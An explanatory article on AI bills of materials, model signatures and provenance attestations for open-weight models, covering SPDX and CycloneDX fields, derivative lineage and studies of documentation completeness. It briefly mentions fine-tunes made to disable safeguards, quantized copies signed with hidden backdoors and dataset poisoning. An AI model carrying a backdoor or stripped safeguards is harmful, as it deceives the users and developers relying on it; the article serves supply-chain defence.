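# AI bills of materials, model signing and machine-readable provenance for released models

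## Released models, their derivatives and the three kinds of record

AI bills of materials, model signatures and provenance attestations are machine-readable records about released AI models, whose developers have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the models, datasets and software that went into a model. A digital signature ties a set of files to the holder of a key. An attestation is a signed statement by a named witness about an artifact or a process, such as a training run. Engineers developed these records for ordinary software and have been adapting them to models during the 2020s.

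Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the files can run the model, alter it and publish the result, and the developer cannot recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that such models spread quickly and irreversibly, that nobody can monitor them centrally, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The files of these altered models contain little information about who made them or from what.

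### The files

Developers usually publish weights on a model hub, a website that hosts model files for download. Hugging Face is the largest; others include Kaggle and NVIDIA's NGC Catalog. Each model normally has its own repository, a folder with a version history. *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the log of one such upload, lists the files for a model based on Qwen2, a design from the Chinese company Alibaba. Four files of between 3.5 and 4 gigabytes each hold the weights, and an index records which weights are in which file. A configuration file gives the shape of the network, such as its 28 layers, and several tokenizer files control how the software splits text into the pieces that the model processes. The 7.6 billion weights take up two bytes each, or 15.2 gigabytes in total.

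These weight files use the safetensors format. Under Hugging Face's specification, each file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header that follows. According to Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, software can read the name, type and shape of each table of numbers from this header. In the Qwen2 upload, everything in the four files apart from the weights takes up about 39 kilobytes. Publishers do not have to include a developer's name, a dataset or a parent model in the header.

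### Derivatives

A derivative is a model made from another model, and its lineage is the chain of models it descends from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four relations between a derivative and its parent.

A fine-tune is a complete new set of weights, produced by training the parent model further on new data. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the user loads on top of the unchanged parent. A release of a LoRA adapter, a common kind, usually consists of the adapter weights and a configuration file. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) counts the exact base model and revision as critical documentation, since the adapter is useless without them. A merge combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging them.

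A quantized copy stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. In GGUF, the format of the popular program llama.cpp, quantization software divides the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block and replaces each weight with a short code, often four bits long. To approximate the original weight, llama.cpp later multiplies the code by the scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.097 becomes the code 5, which llama.cpp reads back as 0.10. People who run models on their own machines typically use quantized copies, usually made by someone other than the original developer, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) observes.

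People who quantize a model sometimes change more than its precision. *Olmo 3 7B Instruct GGUF*, by jondale, is a 4.5-gigabyte copy of a model from the research institute Ai2 with an edited chat template, the text pattern that wraps a user's message before the model receives it. The edit looks harmless, and jondale discloses it in a note, but a user who skipped the note would have to compare the two templates to notice the change.

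Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. The model had eighteen direct children, thirteen of them quantized copies, and all later generations came from two of the fine-tunes. Models at least two derivations from their origin account for only 7% of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

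The hub builds its family trees from a field called base_model, which publishers fill in themselves, and it infers how the models are related if publishers don't specify it. The resulting trees can be imprecise. rombodawg describes *Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-7b* as a merge of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter base model and its instruction-following version, but the hub's tree shows it as a fine-tune of the base model alone. Another account, bartowski, made the quantized copies of the merged model. githubear's fine-tune, *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*, has an empty description page, and someone has quantized it too.

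### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. The Qwen2 upload includes a SHA-256 hash for each weight file. Anyone who downloads the first file, which is 3.9 gigabytes, and computes the same hash, beginning b6d4b6e8, has the file that the publisher uploaded. But an impostor can alter a model and publish the correct hash of the altered file, so a hash alone is no evidence of who made the file.

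A digital signature links a file to a person or organization, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Small numbers can show how RSA, one of the older schemes, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. A checker who knows only the public key raises 16 to the 3rd power, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If someone has altered the file and its hash is now 5, the check fails. Real keys are hundreds of digits long because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use those factors to work out the private key.

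Checking a model's signature shows that the file was signed with a given key, but not that the key belongs to a particular laboratory. Users need another way to establish that, such as the public signing service Sigstore.

### From parts lists to AIBOMs

Manufacturers have long kept bills of materials, structured lists of the parts and sub-assemblies in a product. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, applied the practice to software. Its June notice, *Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency* (2018), announced open meetings on the subject. Allan Friedman, the agency's director of cybersecurity initiatives, said "This is not a new idea" in Nextgov's *NTIA to Host Proof-of-Concept Summit in Software Transparency Effort* (2020).

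NTIA's *Framing Software Component Transparency* (2019) defines a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a nested inventory of components. In its invented example, Acme Application contains Bob's Browser and Bingo Buffer, and the browser contains Carol's Compression Engine. Each component has a row listing its supplier, version, hash, place in the tree and who wrote the row. Bob wrote the row for his browser, but Acme wrote the rows for Carol's engine and Bingo's buffer. Those two rows are one company's claims about another company's product, and the scheme has no measure of how far to trust them. Whoever writes a row can also mark a component's own subcomponents as unknown, which is the default. The document uses the term "transcendent SBOM utopia" for a world in which every supplier describes its own components.

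Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed on May 12, 2021, made the SBOM federal policy. The order compares an SBOM to the list of ingredients on food packaging (Federal Register, 2021). It required the Commerce Department to publish an SBOM's minimum elements within 60 days and to issue guidance on secure software, including on providing purchasers with an SBOM for each product. NTIA published the minimum elements that July.

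Soon afterwards, researchers found a flaw that let attackers take control of machines running log4j, a logging component in a great many programs. According to NTIA (2022), firms with SBOMs quickly found out whether they had log4j and where. The agency was describing its own project and gave no figures, but SBOMs are meant for this sort of search. Federal pressure has since eased. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded a 2022 White House memorandum on software security and let each agency decide whether to require SBOMs from its suppliers.

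SBOM formats for ordinary software could not adequately describe datasets, trained models or fine-tuned checkpoints (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026, *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*). An AIBOM, also called an ML-BOM or SBOM for AI, adds these to the inventory, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for them.

Carol's engine sits inside Acme's product as a component with its own hash, so an inspector can look for it. A fine-tuned model, however, contains no intact copy of its parent, because the extra training may have changed every number. Whatever fields an AIBOM includes, its entry for a parent model is therefore a claim about the past that nobody can confirm by searching the files for the parent's hash.

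### Three questions about a model

Someone who has downloaded a model may want to know what is in it, who published these exact files, and how its makers produced it. Three kinds of record cover these subjects, in order: AI bills of materials, model signatures and provenance records.

| Record | Question | Possible content for a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM | What is in it? | The parent model and its version, the fine-tuning dataset, the licences |
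| Signature | Who published these exact files? | A value that checks against a laboratory's public key and the files' hashes |
| Attestation | How did its makers produce it? | A computing service's signed statement that it ran a given script on given inputs and got files with these hashes |

A released model can have one kind of record without the others. A publisher can sign files without disclosing anything about the training data, and a truthful AIBOM can accompany weights that somebody has since swapped. If a quantizer signs a quantized copy, a user can check that it came from the holder of that key, but not that it is a faithful conversion of the original. Liu and Tsai argue that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a copy with a hidden backdoor. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from repeating the conversion or from a witness's attestation, which is only as reliable as the witness.

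Most published models have no signature or attestation and are usually documented with a model card. On Hugging Face, the card is the repository's README page. It describes the model's purpose, training and limitations in prose, below a short block of machine-readable tags that includes the base_model field. A careful card may contain more than an AIBOM would, but the publisher writes it, can change it at any time, and does not have to support anything in it. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) also criticises cards for being self-reported and for not enforcing checks on the datasets, the training code or any derived model.

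A watermark on a model's outputs is a pattern, usually statistical, that a developer has the model leave in its text or images so that a detector can later recognize them as machine-made. It helps someone find out where a paragraph came from, but it doesn't show what went into a weight file.

### The running example

The sections that follow test each kind of record on the same invented case.

A named laboratory publishes a 7-billion-parameter model on a hub, with whatever records it chooses to attach. The weights take up about 15 gigabytes. An anonymous account downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own data and republishes the full weights under a new name. A second, unconnected account quantizes that version to four bits and uploads it as a single file of 4 or 5 gigabytes. A company downloads this file because it is small and works well, and ships it in an app.

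Some months later the company learns of a fault in the app's answers. The cause might be the laboratory's training data, the data that the anonymous account added, an error or deliberate tampering in the quantization, an edited chat template, or the company's own code. The company has to find the cause to repair the app and to know whom to hold responsible. Others need the answer too, because a fault that goes back to the laboratory may be present in every derivative, while one that began with the fine-tune is limited to that model and those derived from it.

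Suppose the laboratory published an AIBOM, a signature and an attestation about the training run. The signature covers the laboratory's original weight files, none of which is in the app. The AIBOM and the attestation describe the original model, so they help the company only if it can establish that its own file descends from that model. Two other accounts uploaded their own versions between the original model and the company's file, and each could have passed the records on, added its own, or included no records.

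## What an AI bill of materials records: SPDX and CycloneDX

An AIBOM lists each model, dataset and piece of software with an identifier and some properties, and records the relationships between them. Because the file is structured, a program can search it. A company with AIBOMs for all its models could look up every model trained on a certain dataset, provided that the AIBOMs list the dataset.

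The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first designed for ordinary SBOMs, so one file can cover an app, the model inside it and the model's training data. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security.

### Models and datasets in SPDX

SPDX 3 represents each model, dataset, file or person as an element with its own identifier. A relationship is also an element, and it connects one element to one or more others. SPDX (2024), the specification for version 3.0.1, divides the vocabulary into nine profiles, of which only the Core profile is mandatory. Models fall under the AI profile and datasets under the Dataset profile.

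A model's element has the fields of an ordinary software package plus fifteen optional ones. Several take free text. One can describe the training data, algorithms and techniques such as fine-tuning, and another covers the model's limitations. Hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, are listed as name-value pairs, as are test scores. Energy use has separate entries for training, fine-tuning and running the model. A field on sensitive personal information takes "yes", "no" or "no assertion".

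The safety risk field has four grades: low, medium, high and serious. They come from the EU's general method for assessing product safety, and the specification warns that they differ from the categories of the EU AI Act. A model graded "high" in its AIBOM is therefore not necessarily a high-risk system under the Act.

SPDX requires a model's name, supplier, version, release time, download location and primary purpose. SPDX's *AI* page, which defines the AI profile, also requires exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one in the model's files, and the concluded licence is the one the AIBOM's author believes applies. The two can differ, for instance when someone fine-tunes a model licensed only for research and labels the result as free for any use.

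A hash of the weights is optional. The version field accepts any text, so an author can write "v2" and produce a conforming AIBOM that doesn't identify any particular set of files. If somebody later swaps the weights at the download address, a reader can't detect the change from the AIBOM. The profile also doesn't require a link to a training dataset or a parent model.

SPDX gives datasets thirteen fields of their own, including how the data was collected, cleaned and anonymized, its size in bytes, its known biases and its confidentiality. A dataset's record must name an originator, the party the data came from, but a model's record has to name only a supplier, who may have had no part in making the model.

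### Relationships in SPDX

SPDX records a model's lineage as relationships between elements. Its *RelationshipType* vocabulary lists 59 types, whose names link two elements in a sentence, as in model A "trainedOn" dataset B or model A "descendantOf" model C. Other types include "testedOn", "contains" and "dependsOn". No type is specific to fine-tuning, merging or quantizing, so a quantized copy and a heavily retrained model can have the same "descendantOf" link to their parent.

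An author who wants to be more exact can use the Build profile, which SPDX designed to describe how source code becomes a program. The author would describe the fine-tuning run as a build, with the parent model's weights, the dataset and the training script as inputs, the new weights as output, and the settings as parameters. SPDX has no standard label for a fine-tuning build, so different authors may describe the same process differently.

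Two special elements cover models with no listed parent. An author who links a model to the "None" element as its ancestor claims that the model has no ancestors and was trained from scratch. "NoAssertion" can mean that the author tried to find out and failed, didn't try, or chose not to tell, and a reader can't know which.

SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January 2026 and warned that some features might still change. According to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026), version 3.1 has 76 relationship types. Rajbahadur and colleagues say the updated AI and Dataset profiles include ways to track fine-tuning lineage. As of September 2026, SPDX had not announced a final version.

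### How a working group made the SPDX profiles

Rajbahadur and colleagues, some of whom belong to the group that wrote the profiles, report that the SPDX community formed an AI working group in 2021. The group met online for an hour a week and made decisions by consensus. It recruited people by invitation at first, then opened its mailing list to anyone in June 2022. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings. Its 92 participants included researchers, developers, product managers and lawyers, but only 20 of them had attended more than six meetings.

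The SPDX group collected every field that might be useful, then compared the list with existing documents such as model cards. It considered 103 candidates. To be included, a field had to be relevant and possible to represent, and the group had to agree that it was necessary. The final specification has 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets, counting the required fields that come from other profiles. Some fields changed in response to outside comments. After someone at a 2023 conference asked whether software could search the energy field, which was then free text, the group gave it a fixed structure. The group published two release candidates, starting in May 2023, and accepted 16 of the 20 changes submitted for the AI parts. SPDX 3.0 came out in April 2024.

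Early drafts tried to capture every detail of an AI system, but practitioners objected that most organizations don't keep such information. The group therefore deliberately required few fields, limited to information that real projects were likely to have. For example, it created one optional field for biases already known to the author instead of listing every possible kind of bias.

Rajbahadur and colleagues describe the project as action research, a method in which researchers intervene in a practice, observe the results and revise. They acknowledge that they applied this description afterwards. They also tested the finished profiles in four ways.

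The team first compared the fields with regulations. The profiles could record 13 of the 14 kinds of information that Articles 49 and 60 of the EU AI Act require about high-risk systems, all except the parties involved in testing. They also covered everything in the American and European medical device rules that the team examined, partly because those rules require summaries and descriptions, which fit into free-text fields. The team then took six uses for AIBOMs proposed by a group that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had convened, and derived 46 concrete requirements from eight studies on those subjects. The profiles could represent all 46. Members of two working groups who reviewed the mapping broadly agreed with it, but said that a line-by-line check would take more time.

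The third test consisted of interviews with ten practitioners from outside the working group, held between 2022 and mid-2023. The interviewers asked what information they needed about AI systems, without showing them the proposed fields. Everything the practitioners asked for matched a field, except configuration and deployment, which the group postponed until version 3.1. Some matches are loose, such as hardware information, which corresponds to the fields for sensors and energy use. The practitioners' list includes data lineage but not parent models. Most of the interviews probably took place before fine-tuning other people's models became so common, which may explain the gap.

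Finally, a large multinational software company tried the specification between June and September 2024. The specification's fields covered every item on the company's internal checklists, and 60% of the fields in existing model cards could be filled from an AIBOM. For third-party models, software could collect 40% of the AIBOM fields automatically from websites and hubs, and the rest had to come from somebody who knew how the model was made. The 40% figure is the most informative for released models, because the other tests mainly show that SPDX has a place for the information.

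### Models and datasets in CycloneDX

OWASP released CycloneDX 1.5, the first version to support AI, in June 2023, ten months before SPDX 3.0. Version 1.7 followed in October 2025, and the standards body Ecma International adopted it that December as the second edition of ECMA-424, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* gives a release date of fall 2026. SPDX is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, but the 2021 edition predates the AI fields. A draft ISO/IEC revision includes both profiles.

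A CycloneDX file lists components, and a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) recommends identifying the model with a package URL, a standard identifier made up of the hub, the account, the model's name and a commit hash. The commit hash identifies one state of the repository, so it is more precise than a version number.

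Most of the AI information is in a model card embedded in the component, which has fixed fields, unlike the README on a hub. The first part of the card covers the model's task, design, datasets and training approach. The second contains test results, and the third covers intended users, limitations, ethical considerations, energy use and effects on groups at risk of unfair treatment. The energy entries are more detailed than those in SPDX and cover nine stages of a model's life, the energy source and the equivalent carbon dioxide emissions.

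Some fields fit large language models poorly because the first version of the card drew heavily on an older toolkit from Google's TensorFlow project. The approach field takes a single value, such as "supervised" or "self-supervised". The guide lists Alibaba's Qwen-7B as "supervised", although such models go through several stages of training with different approaches. Version 1.7 has no hyperparameter field, so hyperparameters go into a general list of named properties.

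An example in the guide gives Qwen-7B's score on a test of general knowledge as 58.2, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The score should lie inside the interval, but a program that checks only the file's structure would accept the file.

An author can describe a dataset briefly inside the model card, which suits private data, or list it as a separate component and have the model card refer to it. OWASP CycloneDX prefers a separate component for most security and legal purposes because it can record where the dataset came from.

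Lineage goes into a field called pedigree, which lists ancestors and any known descendants. Each ancestor is a component and can have its own ancestors. The guide recommends the field for fine-tuning, quantization, conversion to another file format, adapters and pruning (removing weights that contribute little). Its example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 by the company Unsloth, with Meta's model as the ancestor. Only a phrase in the ancestor's free-text description indicates that fine-tuning is involved. The ancestor's identifier also has no commit hash, so a reader can't tell which revision of Meta's model Unsloth started from.

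### The anonymous fine-tune in both formats

Suppose the anonymous account in the running example is called anon-tuner, its fine-tune helper-7b, the laboratory's model lab-7b and the dataset helper-chats. If the account chose to write an AIBOM, the main part in SPDX 3.0.1 could look like this:

```json
{
  "@graph": [
    {
      "type": "ai_AIPackage",
      "spdxId": "urn:example:helper-7b",
      "name": "helper-7b",
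      "suppliedBy": "urn:example:anon-tuner",
      "releaseTime": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z",
      "software_packageVersion": "9c1e4ab",
      "software_downloadLocation":
        "pkg:huggingface/anon-tuner/helper-7b@9c1e4ab",
      "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
      "ai_informationAboutTraining": "Fine-tune of all weights"
    },
    {
      "type": "Relationship",
      "from": "urn:example:helper-7b",
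      "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
      "to": ["urn:example:lab-7b"]
    },
    {
      "type": "Relationship",
      "from": "urn:example:helper-7b",
      "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
      "to": ["urn:example:helper-chats"]
    }
  ]
}
```

A complete file would also need entries for the account, the dataset and the laboratory's model, the two licences, and a note of who created each element and when. The CycloneDX 1.7 version puts the same facts inside a single component:

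```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "anon-tuner/helper-7b",
      "publisher": "anon-tuner",
      "version": "9c1e4ab",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/anon-tuner/helper-7b@9c1e4ab",
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [
            {
              "type": "dataset",
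              "name": "helper-chats",
              "classification": "private"
            }
          ]
        }
      },
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "example-lab/lab-7b",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/lab-7b@41d07fe",
            "description": "Base model used for fine-tuning"
          }
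        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Both files name the parent model and the dataset, but the word "fine-tune" appears only in free text. SPDX gives the dataset link a type, so a program can tell that the account used helper-chats for training. CycloneDX uses one list for both training and evaluation data. The lineage is easier to read in CycloneDX because it is in one place, while in SPDX a program has to follow the relationships between elements.

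If anon-tuner named another laboratory's model instead of lab-7b, or left out the ancestor, both files would still be valid. The name "anon-tuner" is enough for the supplier and publisher fields, since neither format requires a legal name.

The company in the example has the second account's quantized copy. That account's AIBOM would name helper-7b as the copy's ancestor, and the company would need helper-7b's own AIBOM to trace the model back to the laboratory. The second account could instead record the whole chain in one file, but then it would be describing a fine-tuning run it had no part in, just as Acme had to describe Carol's compression engine in NTIA's example.

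### Included and absorbed components

A component is included in a product if the product contains an intact copy of it or loads one when it runs. A tokenizer file, for example, is included in a model's release. Training data and parent models are usually absorbed, which means they influenced the weights during training but the release has no copy of them. SPDX has different relationships for the two cases, such as "contains" for an included file and "trainedOn" for an absorbed dataset.

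The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If a tokenizer file has a fault, the developer can use the file's hash to find every product that contains it and replace the file. If a dataset contains text that someone planted to make models misbehave, deleting the dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Their developers have to retrain them or try to train the behaviour away. A particular model may not have picked up the behaviour at all, depending on how often the text appeared and what else the model learned. An AIBOM entry for an absorbed component can give the company in the example a list of models that may be affected, which it then has to test.

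Some derivatives fall between including a parent model as a component and descending from it. Any product that uses an adapter includes the adapter's parent as a component, yet the CycloneDX guide lists adapters under pedigree, next to fine-tunes. A quantized copy keeps none of its parent's weights intact, but repeating the conversion can confirm that it came from that parent. A fine-tune may leave some layers untouched, and those layers remain exact copies even though the hash of the whole file has changed.

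### Hard cases

Some models fit the idea of a separate component badly.

SPDX and CycloneDX can both list the ancestors of a model merged from five others. If the parents' values for one weight are 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.10, their average is 0.14, which does not show that one parent's value was far from the rest. A merge with equal shares of 20% may behave very differently from one that takes 90% from a single parent and 2.5% from each of the others, even though both have the same list of ancestors. An SPDX author can record the shares as build parameters, and a CycloneDX author can put them in named properties, but neither format requires them. The SPDX author must also settle on one concluded licence for the merged model, whatever the licences of the five parents.

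In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. The student contains none of the teacher's weights and may have a completely different design. Calling the teacher an ancestor would overstate the connection, but leaving it out would hide where the student's behaviour came from. SPDX allows a more accurate description, in which the teacher "generates" a dataset and the student is "trainedOn" that dataset. A search that follows only "descendantOf" links would then miss the teacher. The dataset's required originator is also unclear, because it could be the teacher's developer or the person who wrote the prompts. The CycloneDX guide doesn't mention distillation among the changes to record in a pedigree.

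SPDX requires a download location for every dataset, but the location only has to be correct when the author creates the file, so the entry remains correct even if the dataset is later deleted and the link stops working. The availability field has five options, such as direct download or access after registration, but none for data that its owner has withdrawn. If the author included a hash, someone with an old copy could show that it is the same data. Without a hash, the entry does little more than name the dataset. Some datasets were incompletely documented while they were still available. Rajbahadur and colleagues point out that ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image collections, don't fully disclose their sources.

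Many apps use a closed model that is available only through an API, which sends their requests to the developer's servers. The app's maker has no weights or hash, and the developer may change the model without changing its name. An SPDX entry for a model requires a download location. Since there is none here, whoever writes the entry would have to put something else, such as the address of the service. CycloneDX fits better because it can list services as well as files. The candidate for SPDX 3.1 adds a Service profile, which Bennet presents as a response to cloud systems that package lists describe inadequately. In either format, the entry shows which service the app used, but the app's maker can't check which model the service ran on a given day.

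### Converting between the formats

A company that receives AIBOMs in both SPDX and CycloneDX may want to convert them to a single format. A converter can carry over names, versions, licences and parent models, because both formats have fields for them. Other information has no exact match.

| Information | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 | Effect of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Separate relationships | One list of datasets | CycloneDX loses the distinction |
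| Safety risk | Four grades | No field for a grade | The grade becomes a custom property |
| Missing parent | "None" or "NoAssertion" | No such entries in the pedigree | CycloneDX loses the difference between no parent and no information |
| Energy | Amounts for three stages | Nine stages, energy sources and emissions | SPDX loses the sources, the emissions and some stages |
| Fairness | Free text | Separate fields for the group, the harm and the remedy | SPDX keeps the text but loses the structure |
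| Test scores | Names and values, with a decision threshold | Scores with confidence intervals | Each format loses details that the other has |

SPDX and CycloneDX both allow custom fields, so a careful converter could preserve almost everything. But other programs wouldn't recognize those fields, so a search for models with a "serious" safety risk would miss any model whose grade was stored in one.

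Conversion can also change who appears to be responsible for a model. The CycloneDX guide's example for Qwen-7B lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face, the hub, as the supplier. SPDX requires a supplier for a model, but the originator is optional. A converter that copied only the fields SPDX requires would therefore keep Hugging Face and drop Alibaba Cloud.

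## How complete and accurate published records are

A record such as an AIBOM has a valid format if a program can read it under the rules of SPDX or CycloneDX. Its fields are filled if they contain anything, meaningful if the contents would help a reader, and true if the contents match how the developer made the model. An AIBOM for helper-7b that described it as "a model" and named the wrong ancestor would be valid and have both fields filled, but the description would be useless and the ancestor false.

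Most studies of published records count how many fields are filled in, because a program can do that for thousands of models. Judging whether the text in a field is meaningful usually requires reading it, and checking whether it is true requires evidence from outside the record, such as the model's weights.

### AIBOMs for 97,940 models

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) starts from 2,942,466 public model records and keeps the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated an AIBOM for each of these models themselves, so their results describe how much of an AIBOM could be filled in from Hugging Face, not AIBOMs that developers had published.

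The team used the OWASP AIBOM Generator, an open-source program that turns the information on a model's hub page into a CycloneDX file. Its creators introduced it at the security conference RSAC in 2025 and later gave it to OWASP, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). The generator reads the model's tags, card and configuration file, and gives the resulting AIBOM a score out of 100:

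score = P × (20R + 20M + 20C + 30D + 10E)

Each letter in the brackets is the share of fields present in one category. R covers the fields that CycloneDX requires, M metadata such as the model's purpose and supplier, C basic facts such as its name and licence, D the model-card fields, and E links to papers, source code and other outside material. P lowers the score by 10% if two or three "critical" fields are missing and by 20% if four or more are. It takes off another 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing.

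The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7, which 269 models reached. On average, the AIBOMs had all the required fields, 82% of the basic facts, 68% of the links, 40% of the metadata and 20% of the model-card fields.

These scores have a high floor. A model with the lowest result in every category would get 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points, and the 5% penalty would reduce that to 46.6, which is the lowest score in the study. The average score is less than eight points higher.

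Part of the minimum score comes from the required fields, which are the format's name and version, a serial number and the AIBOM's own version number. These fields describe the AIBOM rather than the model, and the generator fills them in automatically. *Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (Li, 2025) quotes the generator's settings, which mark the format field "always_include" and the field on explaining the model's behaviour "include_if_available". This source is a machine-translated blog post about an earlier version of the generator, but the 100% result is consistent with it. A perfect score for required fields is therefore evidence only that the AIBOM's format is valid.

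The generator also inserts placeholder text. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than a placeholder. This was their only test for meaningful content, and they didn't test whether any entry was true.

Of the AIBOMs, 73.14% included a licence, 39.35% datasets, 25.40% hyperparameters, 16.74% technical limitations and 9.76% a safety risk assessment. Only 19 models had an entry for energy consumption. Models with one kind of documentation were more likely to have others. Of those with both a paper and a dataset, 49% listed limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither.

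Many of the top-scoring models were quantized copies from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, possibly because people who quantize a model often copy the original developer's card. The quantized file in the running example could score highly in the same way, even if nobody had documented the fine-tune it came from.

### Gaps in the cards and gaps in the tool

Intended use, ethical considerations, test metrics and information about training were among the fields missing from every AIBOM. Publishers' omissions could fully explain this only if none of the 97,940 models had a usable statement of its purpose. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the generator's extraction may have affected which fields appeared, but they still count these fields among the gaps in documentation.

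In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) tested a second generator, also called ALOHA, on 312 models drawn at random from the 1,643 on Hugging Face with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. Few publishers follow the hub's template for model cards, so the team first looked at the headings in the cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models. Of these cards, 699 had a section called "Uses" and 1,129 had one called "Training Procedure". ALOHA also recognizes common variants of the template's headings, such as "Overview" for "Model Description".

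Like the larger study, the ALOHA test measured whether fields were filled. The team then read the cards to find out why some fields were empty. The last column below adds the cases where they found the information in an unexpected part of the card.

| Information | OWASP generator, 97,940 models | ALOHA, 312 models | ALOHA plus misplaced information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73% | 91% | 94% |
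| Description | 0.22% (meaningful) | 43% | 82% |
| Datasets | 39% | 28% | 38% |
| Intended use | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| Test results | 0% | 13% | 46% |
| Energy or emissions | 0.02% | 0.6% | 2% |

Models with 100 likes are probably better documented than the average model with 100 downloads, which may explain some of the difference. But it can't plausibly explain the zeros for intended use and test results, or why one study found almost no descriptions while the other found them in most cards. Those figures mainly reflect the OWASP generator, but energy use was almost always missing even when people read the cards.

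*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards at three levels of depth, which comes closer to measuring meaningful content than counting fields does. Over 90% of the cards included evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how far people can explain the model's outputs.

Publishers are responsible for most of the missing information. Of the 1,470 empty fields in ALOHA's AIBOMs, 78% were empty because the model card did not contain the information and 22% because it was in an unexpected section. In the few remaining cases, users had to accept conditions before reading the card.

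Neither study reports how often the AIBOMs named a parent model. ALOHA puts the parent in a list of custom properties instead of CycloneDX's pedigree field, so a program that searches pedigrees would miss it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the hub don't document a parent. Some of these have no parent, but the hub's data doesn't show how many. Datasets are also hard to trace. In a sample of 152,246 models, nearly all with at least one like, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*) could link only 39,942 (26%) to a dataset on the hub, even when they counted the datasets of a model's ancestors.

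### Changes from parent to derivative

In an August 2025 study of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues compared the records of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models. The listed licences differed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000.

Laufer and colleagues found that when a derivative's licence differs from that of its parent model, the change tends to go in one direction. They could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of changes went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. The order runs broadly from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. If the changes were random mistakes, each would be about as common as its reverse. The Gemma licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the Gemma terms. When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model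 has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these provisions.

The comparison covers only labels, so it doesn't prove that 48,000 publishers broke a licence. Some may have had permission, and some of the parents' labels may be wrong. But an AIBOM that repeats a derivative's label may list rights that the publisher had no power to grant.

Laufer and colleagues found that about 67% of the models they studied had a model card. Nearly all of those with a known parent or derivative had one, though some cards were only a few characters long. Parents' cards were on average about twice as long as their derivatives', a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of the derivatives' cards contained "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that training software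 generated the text. Such a card may well list the training settings accurately, since the software had access to them, but the software cannot determine where the data came from.

The study includes only relationships recorded on Hugging Face, so these figures leave out any fine-tune whose publisher never named the parent model. Those models may be the least documented.

### Licence labels and licence files

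Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the licence labels of 4,077 models against the files in the models' repositories. All the models were used in applications on GitHub and were labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licences let people reuse a model freely if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 4.2% of the models included the full licence text, and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications, 74.2% included both.

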